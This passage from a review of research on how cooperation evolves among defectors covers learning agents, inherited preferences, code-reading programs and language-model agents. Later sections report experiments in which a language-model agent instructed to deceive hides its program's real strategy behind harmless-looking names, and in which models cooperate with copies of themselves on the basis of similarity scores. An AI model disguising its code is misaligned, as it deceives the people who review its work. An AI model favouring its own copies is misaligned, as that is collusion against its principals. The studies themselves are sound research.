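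Hawk-dove is a snowdrift game in which doves share food, while hawks take it from doves but injure each other. LOLA didn't change the average outcome in this game. Both kinds of population approached the usual mixture of hawks and doves, with most individuals specialising in one role, but LOLA populations took longer to settle. Two LOLA learners trained only against each other had played hawk more often, 70% of the time. Random pairing seems to have removed this effect. Bouteiller and colleagues warn that lasting partnerships would give different results.

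### Learners that start out preferring to defect

Geng and colleagues report several simulations in which Q-learners begin with estimates that favour defection and end up cooperating. In a repeated donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, pairs of learners that react to the previous round moved from always defecting (ALLD) to win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy is stable when γ, the weight a learner gives to the next round relative to the current one, exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.25 here. The simulations used γ = 0.999.

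Tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome for these learners, because a learner facing a tit-for-tat player stops playing tit-for-tat itself. It does best to always cooperate if γ exceeds c/b, and to always defect otherwise.

Cooperation also emerged among agents with no memory of their partner's moves when their actions affected a shared environment. Mutual cooperation kept the benefit at 5, and any defection lowered it to 2 in the next round. Unconditional cooperation is then stable if γ exceeds c/(5 − 2), or one third, because defecting lowers an agent's own future payoffs.

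These learners were less committed to defection than their initial estimates suggest, because the exploration rate began at 1 and fell to 0.01. Their first moves were therefore random, and about half were cooperative. The results show that learners can abandon a belief in defection after sampling widely, but not that a few cooperative moves among many defections would be enough.

Other studies of Q-learners also find that the outcome depends on more than the game. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma who reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on how fast they learn and how much they value future rewards. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), which adds reputation, a strong enough dilemma produces two stable outcomes, and the starting configuration largely determines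 which one the agents reach.

One of Geng and colleagues' simulations does begin with agents that mostly defect. In a one-round stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, the barrier is one third. Exploration stayed at 10%, so learners that preferred defection cooperated in only about 5% of their moves. They could still switch to cooperation by chance, because they updated their estimates from a limited batch of encounters. Learners with large batches kept defecting, while smaller batches made the estimates noisier and the switch to cooperation faster, much as small populations help rare cooperators past a barrier.

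In Geng and colleagues' approximation for rare exploration and large batches, the rate at which learners escape defection in this game falls roughly as exp(−0.6B), where B is the batch size, and the rate at which they return to it falls as exp(−40B). Learners that escape would therefore almost never go back, but each additional encounter in a batch nearly halves their rate of escape.

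## What if what is inherited is a preference?

The agents in earlier sections inherited a move, a strategy or a level of investment. Offspring might instead inherit their parents' preferences and decide for themselves how to act on them. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them, and chooses the actions that maximize its utility. But how many offspring it has depends only on its material payoff, the points it earns in the game. Utility functions that lead agents to earn high payoffs therefore spread, even if those agents value something other than payoff. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) traces the approach to work by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in the early 1990s, with forerunners in Robert Frank and Thomas Schelling.

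### From a dilemma to a coordination game

Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 4.5 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, so that the payoffs are 5, 4.5, 1 and 0. Suppose also that an agent weights its partner's payoff by 0.15 and its own by 0.85.

| Outcome | Material payoff | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 4.25 |
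| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

The agent now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector, so it sees the dilemma as a stag hunt. If it knows that its partner is selfish, both defect and earn 1 point each, as two selfish agents would. If its partner shares its concern, they may cooperate and earn 4.5 each. The concerned agent loses nothing when paired with selfish agents and gains when paired with its own kind, so its invasion barrier is zero.

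The concern must be neither too weak nor too strong. With a weight λ on the partner's payoff, an agent sees a stag hunt when

(T − R)/(T − S) < λ < (P − S)/(T − S)

which here means between 0.1 and 0.2. Below that range the agent always defects, and above it the agent cooperates even with defectors. The range exists only if R + P exceeds T + S, or in other words if defecting against a cooperator gains less than cooperating with a defector loses. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail this test. With them, a weight of 0.3 produces a snowdrift game, in which the agent exploits cooperators and gives in to defectors. In the donation game the two limits coincide at c/(b + c), so a growing concern turns an unconditional defector straight into an unconditional cooperator.

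Norman arrives at the same restriction with a different kind of preference, one for a particular move whatever the partner does. When R + P is larger than T + S, he finds stable populations that cooperate and none that defect. When it is smaller, defection is stable. Stability here means that a population near the cooperative state stays near it, so the result doesn't show whether a population of defectors would ever get there.

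### The advantage of blushing

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, by the economist Robert Frank (1987), begins with blushing. Blushing can expose a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but people trust someone who is known to blush when lying. Frank applies this to dealings in which people would benefit from committing themselves to a course of action that they will later want to abandon. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's argument in that book that emotions hold people to such commitments. Guilt restrains people when they would gain by cheating, and anger drives them to punish a cheat when they would be better off letting the matter go.

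The argument depends on other people being able to see the disposition. In *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Epstein works through Frank's case of cooperators and defectors who look alike and pair up at random. This is the ordinary one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperators die out whenever the population starts with both types.

Hidden concern for others fails for the same reason. The partner doesn't know about it, so it can change only its owner's behaviour. In a one-round dilemma, an agent whose concern makes it cooperate gives up payoff each time, and an agent whose concern never affects its choices gains nothing from it. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, describe this as the main result of the field: concern for others can be stable if players observe one another's utility functions before acting, and otherwise selection favours agents that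 value exactly their own fitness. Concern for relatives is an exception, because assortment directs help towards others who carry the same concern. Another exception appears in Epstein's own simulations, where look-alike agents move about a grid and die if their accumulated payoff becomes negative. Cooperators survive there in clusters, but not when he pairs agents at random.

In practice, judging someone's character takes effort. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a cooperator can give up 0.3 to check partners and be sure of pairing with another cooperator. It then earns 2.7, while defectors are left to pair with one another and earn 1. A cooperator that doesn't check and pairs at random averages 3x, where x is the share of cooperators, so checking is worthwhile only while x is below 90%. Above that share, cooperators stop checking and defectors do better again. If checking takes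 0.6 instead, the population settles at 80% cooperators rather than 90%. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* attributes the same pattern to Frank's model, in which harder detection leaves a higher proportion of defectors.

A fixed fee favors rare cooperators because it doesn't rise with the longer search they would need to find one another. If the fee is instead 0.3 for each candidate examined, the total depends on the cooperators' share of the population, x. A cooperator examines 1/x candidates on average before it finds another cooperator, so searching earns it 3 − 0.3/x. This exceeds the defectors' 1 only if x is above 15%. For cooperators to spread from 1%, the fee per candidate must be below 0.02.

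Defectors may also learn to fake the signs of a good character. *Passions Within Reason* argues that agents will scrutinize others more closely as they lose more to cheats. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* adds that, by the same logic, cheats should put more effort into deception as the gains from cheating grow, and that the resulting arms race may leave neither side ahead. Fakers profit only when they meet cooperators, so they threaten cooperation more once it has spread than while it is starting, as did the impostors who undid the secret handshake.

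### A population that begins selfish

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulate the evolution of the weight λ. Paired agents know each other's exact weights and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it, a pair of choices that neither would change alone. Material payoffs determine reproduction. Offspring inherit their parent's weight, except that one in a thousand gets a new weight drawn at random between 0 and 1.

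Every run starts with 10,000 agents whose weight is zero. Such agents always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the population starts with no cooperators. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation evolved when R was above 4, which is again the condition R + P > T + S.

The payoffs at R = 4.5 show how cooperation starts. About ten mutants appear in each generation, and on average one of them has a weight between 0.1 and 0.2. These agents are conditional cooperators, and selfish agents cannot exploit them. In the model, two agents that both see the game as a stag hunt randomise between their moves. With weights of 0.15, each cooperates half the time, and they average about 2.6 points, well above the 1 point that selfish agents earn from each other.

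Most of the other mutants have weights above 0.2 and cooperate unconditionally. They slow the process, because a selfish agent earns 5 from one of them and a conditional cooperator earns only 4.5. By these payoffs, conditional cooperators outgrow selfish agents only if they number more than about three for every ten unconditional cooperators. This condition is easily met at the start, because selfish agents exploit the unconditional cooperators and soon eliminate them.

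Cooperation doesn't stay steady. Unconditional cooperators earn 4.5 from conditional ones, who earn less than that from each other, so the unconditional type spreads. The population then cycles much as it did with tit-for-tat. Salahshour and Couzin find these cycles in well-mixed populations and weaker ones on a grid, where there are also fewer defectors. With smaller populations or rarer mutations, the whole population can become one type by chance for a time, and periods of high and low cooperation alternate.

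According to the paper's abstract, evolved altruists solve all the known strategic problems of games with two players and two moves. The simulations don't support so broad a claim. Selfish agents remain dominant when R is below 4, which includes the usual value of 3. The stag hunt results are also less relevant here than they look, because selfish agents in that game already randomise. With payoffs of R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, they cooperate half the time before any altruism has evolved.

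The model depends most on the assumption that individuals know their partner's weight perfectly. Salahshour and Couzin defend this assumption for small groups and for populations with reputations or visible cues, and they leave uncertainty about motives to future research.

### Competing with agents that don't calculate

In these models every agent reasons from its preferences. An agent might instead act the same way with every partner. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper published by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, models competition between the two kinds of agent. Its main example is a game, different from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose how much effort to make and each one's effort raises or lowers the other's payoff.

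For instance, suppose an agent earns x(1 + y/2 − x) when it makes effort x and its partner makes effort y. Egoists value only their own payoff, while altruists value their own plus a third of their partner's. If agents know each other's preferences, the equilibrium payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is an egoist |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0.469 | 0.446 |
| Egoist | 0.465 | 0.444 |

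Altruists earn more than egoists against either type, so they spread from any starting share. An egoist who meets an altruist expects it to put in more effort, which makes the egoist's own effort more productive. The egoist therefore responds to the altruist's preference by putting in more effort too.

An agent that always makes an effort of 0.75, as two altruists do when they meet, also earns 0.469 among altruists, so its numbers can drift upwards. But it doesn't respond to its partner, and an egoist earns slightly more against it, 0.473. Once these fixed players make up about half of the population, egoists can invade. The paper proves for a general class of games that altruism is no longer the only stable outcome when agents with fixed actions can compete. A population that plays the way egoists do can also persist, and neither outcome is stable enough to drive out every newcomer that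 earns the same payoff.

Reasoning about each partner also takes time and energy. The paper shows that if this lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the action that egoists would choose in equilibrium. The same penalty keeps out the secret handshake, which is more complex than a fixed action because it must tell partners apart.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 4.5, fixed defectors behave just as selfish agents do, so they change nothing if reasoning doesn't reduce payoffs. But suppose conditional cooperators lose 0.1 per encounter by working out what their partner values, while fixed defectors lose nothing. Conditional cooperators with weights of 0.15 then need to make up more than about 6% of the population to spread. A 1% minority could spread only if the loss were below about 0.016.

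Preferences can recover their advantage when agents play many different games, because one preference can guide choices in all of them, whereas a fixed strategy needs a separate action for each. The paper simulates populations that play two versions of the effort game, with a penalty for each additional action an agent has to store. When the penalty was large enough and the agents' efforts affected each other strongly, populations ended up with agents guided by preferences. When effort mostly harmed the partner, spite evolved instead of altruism, and payoffs were nearly as low as they could be.

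The paper acknowledges that the required cost per action may seem unrealistically large next to the cost of reasoning, but argues that the ability to reason has a one-time cost, whereas learning and recognising the right response has a cost in every new situation. That is plausible for animals with varied social lives, though the simulations don't quantify it. The simulations also start with a random mixture of fixed and preference-driven strategies, so they provide little evidence about how a minority of altruists would fare among defectors.

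### Inferring what a partner wants

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, drop the assumption that motives are visible. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by its belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If a gift costs c and is worth b to the partner, it gives when

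belief × b > c

This is Hamilton's rule with a belief in place of relatedness. For b = 3 and c = 1, the belief must exceed one third.

The agent starts with a belief of one half that its partner is also a reciprocator, so it gives at the first opportunity. It then updates by Bayes' rule, shifting its belief towards the type that best explains what the partner did. Suppose the other possible types are selfish agents and unconditional altruists, each with a starting probability of one quarter, and an agent makes a mistake 2.5% of the time. A single unprovoked refusal then lowers the belief from 50% to about 2.5%, and the agent stops giving. If the partner had reason to think it was dealing with a selfish agent, a refusal lowers the belief much less, because a fellow reciprocator would have refused as well. To make this distinction, each agent tracks what the partner could have concluded from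 the events both of them saw.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in randomly generated games in which a donor chooses whom to help and at what cost. No two decisions were the same, so strategies such as tit-for-tat could not be used. Populations of ten contained Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish agents and altruists. In the long run, reciprocators were the most common type when each pair played at least three games, and selfish agents were when pairs played fewer. With nine games per pair, reciprocators remained the most common until about 30% of actions were mistaken. They also did well when no pair met twice, if enough of the others could watch. But if observers misread 7.5% or more of what they saw, selfish agents outcompeted them.

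In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed in populations of 100 against strategies including ALLD, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift and an extortion strategy. It was the most common strategy in nearly all the settings tested. Cooperation among the simpler strategies collapsed when more than 10% of moves were errors, while the reciprocators withstood two to three times as many. Reciprocators become nearly certain of their partner as the game goes on, so they forgive late mistakes more readily than early ones.

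These figures are long-run averages from a process where new types keep appearing, so they don't describe a run from a chosen starting mix. We can infer from them that the population leaves defection at some point, but not how long that takes or whether another strategy has to spread first. In the populations of ten, a single mutant is already 10% of the total.

The initial belief of one half is also far too optimistic for a reciprocator among defectors. If 1% of the population were reciprocators and the agent started from that figure, it would value a gift worth 3 at only 0.03 and would never give up 1 to provide it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their results are robust to the starting belief. This makes sense in the generated games, because more than a third of the costs drawn are zero. An agent with even a slight belief that its partner is a reciprocator gives when giving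 is free, and so reveals its motives without risk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation is never free, so a reciprocator has to open at a cost to itself. It therefore faces a barrier, as tit-for-tat does.

### Which models start from defection?

Salahshour and Couzin's model bears most directly on the question, because everyone in it defects at the start and cooperation still evolves. Cooperation evolves only in the milder dilemmas, and only because agents can read one another's preferences accurately and without losing any payoff.

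Dridi and Akçay's model covers the donation game, where a simple weight on the partner's payoff could not produce conditional cooperation. Players don't need to know anyone's preferences. Pairs play many rounds and learn by trial and error, and evolution shapes how rewarding each of the four outcomes feels. "Selfish" learners find defecting rewarding whatever the partner does. "Realistic" learners find an outcome rewarding when it brings them a material gain and unpleasant when it brings a loss.

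Two Realistic learners sometimes settle on mutual cooperation and otherwise on mutual defection. A Realistic learner paired with a Selfish one learns to defect. So once learning has finished, Realistic learners earn as much against Selfish learners as Selfish learners earn against one another, and they earn more on average when paired with each other. Dridi and Akçay show that Realistic learners can always invade a Selfish population, and that they need no concern for their partners' welfare to do so. But learners who find only their own cooperation rewarding lose to every other type in pairwise competition.

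Defection could return after a population had escaped it. In simulations with populations of 2,000, games of 150 rounds and freely mutating utilities, the population spent about 15% to 20% of its time in the Selfish class. Shorter games favoured defection more strongly. The proof covers only what agents earn after they have finished learning, and in games of ten rounds many never finish. In those games, selfish learners, who need to learn only one response, were the most common type at every benefit-to-cost ratio that Dridi and Akçay tried.

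## What changes when agents can inspect one another?

In two earlier models, cooperators could spread from any starting share because they could tell what kind of partner they had. Handshakers relied on a signal, which impostors could copy. The agents with inherited preferences could read one another's motives, but only by assumption. A computer program can show what kind of partner it is by revealing its code. Because the code determines what the program does, an impostor that copied it would cooperate too.

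### Programs that read code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

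*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that can sustain cooperation in a single round. One is Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn R each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most P.

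DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", can cooperate with agents that aren't copies of itself. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can defect against DupocBot while DupocBot cooperates.

Two DupocBots are harder to predict, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. If a short enough proof that both cooperate exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. The proof system can itself prove that if such a proof exists, both cooperate. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system that can prove this kind of conditional about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Andrew Critch and colleagues used a version of his theorem for proofs of limited length to show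 that two DupocBots cooperate whenever the maximum proof length is large enough.

### The barrier for an inspecting program

Either program earns P against a defector, by defecting, and R against its own kind. These are the same payoffs as the secret handshake's, so the barrier is again zero, and an inspecting program can invade from any positive share. But its advantage over defectors is only x(R − P), where x is its share of the population, so it too spreads slowly while rare.

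If each inspection lowers the program's payoff by k, the barrier returns, as it did for handshakers with a costly signal, at

x* = k / (R − P)

For example (the author's calculation), if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and k is 0.1, the barrier is 5%. At 1% of the population, inspecting programs average 0.92 while defectors earn 1, so the inspecting programs die out. But if one inspection serves for a game of ten rounds, the gain is ten times as large and the barrier falls to 0.5%, well under the 5.9% that tit-for-tat faces in games of that average length.

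Costly inspection also lets unconditional cooperators spread among DupocBots, which cooperate with them. With k = 0.1, unconditional cooperators earn 3 because they avoid the inspection cost, while DupocBots earn 2.9. Once unconditional cooperators spread, defectors can exploit them. Under the replicator equation without mutation, defectors eventually take over from almost every starting mix of these three types, again by the author's calculation. CliqueBot avoids this because it defects against unconditional cooperators.

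Another program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that the partner would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits programs that always cooperate. But Duclaux and colleagues find that when proof length is limited, whether PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs must be.

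### A thousand starting populations

Duclaux and colleagues tested which programs spread under the replicator equation in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 (payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1). Their main library contained eight programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and four others choose a move by simulating how the partner would treat a test program. The last two are DupocBot and CupodBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect.

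Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations uniformly from all possible mixes of the eight programs. Every one reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that treats its partner as the partner would treat CooperateBot.

The simulated populations rarely started out mostly defecting. DefectBot and DupocBot each made up one eighth of the starting population on average. With eight programs, a uniform draw gives DefectBot a majority only once in 128 draws, and a share of more than 99% about once in a hundred trillion. The simulations therefore show that cooperation has a very large basin of attraction, but they don't test whether it can evolve in a population that starts out almost entirely DefectBot.

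Suppose DefectBot makes up 99% of the population and the other seven programs share the remaining 1% equally. By the author's calculation from the payoffs, DupocBot would then have the highest average payoff of the eight, at 0.021, while DefectBot would earn 0.009. DupocBot would begin to spread, though very slowly.

Full cooperation was slightly less common in some variations. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs that each cooperate with everyone except one target. One of them, for example, cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot. With the trolls present, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Adding two more proof-searching programs to the library brought the figure back to 100%. In the original library, the outcomes of two pairings depend on the same unsolved problem about proof lengths. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed in the main results,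 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

The remaining 4.1% were still at full defection after a billion units of time. DupocBot can in principle invade such a population, since its barrier is zero. But for the invasion to take that long, its share must have fallen to roughly one in two billion, so it would have died out in a population of a million agents.

### Seeing part of a partner

Few agents can read one another completely, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only the probability that its partner was each of the eight programs. A program cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability above a chosen level of caution. With a caution of 0.8, it has to be more than 80% sure that its partner is one of those programs.

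Transparency here is the fraction of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for full identification. In one set of experiments, programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in the other, if their code looked alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
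|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every simulated population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and all cooperated fully at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. Under the other answer to the proof-length problem, cooperation still took over at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

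These thresholds probably make rare cooperators look more successful than they would be, because the probabilities a program receives don't depend on how common each type is. If 99% of the population is DefectBot, a partner that looks equally like DupocBot and DefectBot is a defector 99 times in 100. A program that treats the two as equally likely will cooperate with far too many defectors.

A small rate of such mistakes is enough to restore the barrier. Suppose that inspecting programs always recognise one another but mistake a defector for their own kind with probability q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the author's calculation gives

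x* = q / (2 − 3q)

If inspectors misjudge one defector in ten, they must make up more than 5.9% of the population to spread. A 1% minority of inspectors can spread only if they misjudge fewer than about one defector in 52.

The information must also reveal what a program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their program's move without changing what the partner observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Likewise, testing a program beforehand deters defection only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real encounter.

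### Programs written by language models

People wrote, or at least specified, the programs in these theories. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could predict a strategy's behavior from its code. Each model was given 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The most accurate model they tested, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after they removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with random strings.

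Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then created three types of agent by giving the same model, Kimi-K2, different instructions. Payoff maximisers were told to get the highest score. Cooperative maximisers were also told to seek a high score, but to avoid deceiving or harming their opponent and to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive maximisers were allowed to mislead their opponent, including by how their code looked. Each agent wrote a program, saw its results and its opponent's program, and then wrote another.

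The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. Any coin gives its collector one point, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two, so players cooperate by leaving those coins alone.

To see which type would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs between types into the replicator equation and started with a third of the population in each type. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from this and the other starting mixes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. The outcome therefore depends on the starting mix, and a small enough cooperative minority cannot displace the deceptive type.

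An equal mix of the three types is far from a population of defectors. The types describe agents' instructions rather than their strategies, so an agent instructed to be deceptive can still write a program that cooperates most of the time. The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma also didn't depend much on inspection. The programs used their opponent's code most at the start, then much less as agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat. Much of their cooperation therefore came from reciprocity over the ten rounds of each game.

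### Similarity and shared weights

A program may be able to learn how similar its partner is to itself without reading the partner's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that observe a single number, the difference between their own decision rule and their partner's. Each agent cooperates if that number is no larger than its own threshold.

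In one example, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The observed difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the observed difference never exceeds them, so both agents always cooperate. Suppose one agent lowers its threshold by a small amount h. It now defects with probability 2h, because its threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. Its partner defects with probability h. Each defection is worth 1 to the defector and takes 3 from the other player, so on average the agent gains 2h from its own defections and loses 3h from its partner's. A slightly less cooperative agent therefore can't profit from looking almost the same as its partner.

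The example also has a zero barrier, though Oesterheld and colleagues don't present it as an invasion. An agent with a threshold of 1 observes a difference of at least 1 from one with a threshold of 0, so it defects except in exact ties. It earns 1 from these defectors, the same as they earn from one another, and 3 from its own kind. But any threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if everyone shares it, so a population could settle at partial cooperation.

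Learning agents had more trouble reaching cooperation. When Oesterheld and colleagues started neural networks at random and let each learn the best response to the other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated rules.

AI agents may often be similar because many run on the same model, with the same weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. If those weights also determine how cooperative an agent is, copies of a model are like relatives that share a gene. When copies meet one another more often than chance would predict, the result is assortment, and with enough of it a cooperative model would spread even if its copies couldn't recognise one another.

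Having only a few models in use doesn't by itself create assortment. If half of all agents run one model, half run another, and they pair at random, agents running either model are equally likely to meet a cooperator. The assortment r is then zero, and selection favours the model that defects. There would be assortment if a company's agents dealt mainly with each other, but there might not be in an open market with only two suppliers.

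Shared weights could still influence an agent that reasons about them. If my partner will probably decide as I do, then my cooperating is evidence that my partner will cooperate too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since my choice doesn't cause my partner's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models respond to this reason in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight defected practically every time. The researchers then gave each model a figure for its similarity to its partner, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

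Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

Many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same move, but they differed on what the partner would do otherwise. By this reasoning, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that expects a dissimilar partner to defect should cooperate when similarity exceeds about 33%. If it expects a dissimilar partner to make the opposite move to its own, it should cooperate only when similarity exceeds about 71%.

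Selection would favour cooperating on the basis of a similarity score only if the score predicted what partners do. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless number is as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator. Models also tended to judge themselves highly similar to others after reading the others' reasoning, which a defector could exploit.

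### Unreadable, disguised and unfamiliar partners

Inspecting a partner is much harder when the partner is a neural network. If two networks take each other's weights as input, at least one has to process a network as large as itself or larger. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose networks to do this. Giving the agents a score for how similar they are avoids the problem, but then they depend on whoever measures the similarity.

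Code that people can read may still mislead them. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It told the model writing the code to hide this behind harmless-looking names and to describe the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The finished program did predict the opponent's move, but its function names gave no sign of this. Overall, though, deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The test with random names also suggests that misleading labels alone don't prevent a capable model from working out what code does.

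Programs designed to cooperate may also fail to recognise one another. If one character of a CliqueBot's code is changed, it and the original CliqueBots will defect against each other. If two versions spread among defectors, the more common one grows faster because it meets copies of itself more often, and it eventually eliminates the other. After that, a new version, even one that only corrects a fault, can take over only if it starts as more than half of the population.

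DupocBot can cooperate with programs that are worded differently from it, but not with every program that takes a different approach. For example, it defects against CupodBot, which cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by noting that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot can't cooperate with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

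Looser matching between programs may help them cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without letting the writers of the two programs coordinate. In ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested opening with cooperation and falling back on strategies such as tit-for-tat, so the programs may have kept cooperating for reasons other than similarity.

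## What has selection done in populations of language-model agents?

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent built on one acts on that text. Agents that share a model's weights can still behave differently because each follows a prompt, a written instruction that describes its role and task. Selection can therefore change which weights, prompts or strategies are common. A company can run more copies of one set of weights and retire another. Users can borrow each other's prompts or switch to a model that a friend recommends. In experiments, a model often writes a strategy as text or code, and a simulation then copies it.

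What counts as fitness depends on who does the copying. In simulations, it is usually the payoff from a game. Users keep an assistant that gets them good results, while a developer may choose which version to release by its test scores, sales and complaints. The experimenter sets the starting mix of agents in a simulation, while in a market it results from the choices of many developers and users.

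An agent can also change its behaviour without any selection. If its partner defects, the defection becomes part of the text the agent reads before its next move, and the agent may defect in reply. Its weights and prompt stay the same, and no other agent inherits the change. Selection occurs only if agents that retaliate become more or less common.

None of the experiments below started with 99% defectors. In one, two-thirds of the agents were aggressive by design, and in part of another, nearly all the models happened to defect.

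### Inherited prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, isolate selection on prompts, but their agents solve arithmetic problems and have nobody to cooperate with. Each population had 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 25 rounds and differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market paid them or how well they had done.

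In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for output, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although this market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones.

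A third population replaced agents at random, and its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance. If it was real, rewording alone would account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. The Price equation calculations assumed unbiased inheritance, which may not hold when a language model rewords the prompts, because the model may change them all in the same direction.

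The same problem affects an early cooperation experiment from 2024, in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, giving resources to one another, over ten generations. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, the better-performing half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The first generation wrote its own strategies, so the starting mix reflected each model's tendencies, and nobody set it to be mostly defectors. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the changes might come from a bias in how new agents wrote strategies rather than from selection.

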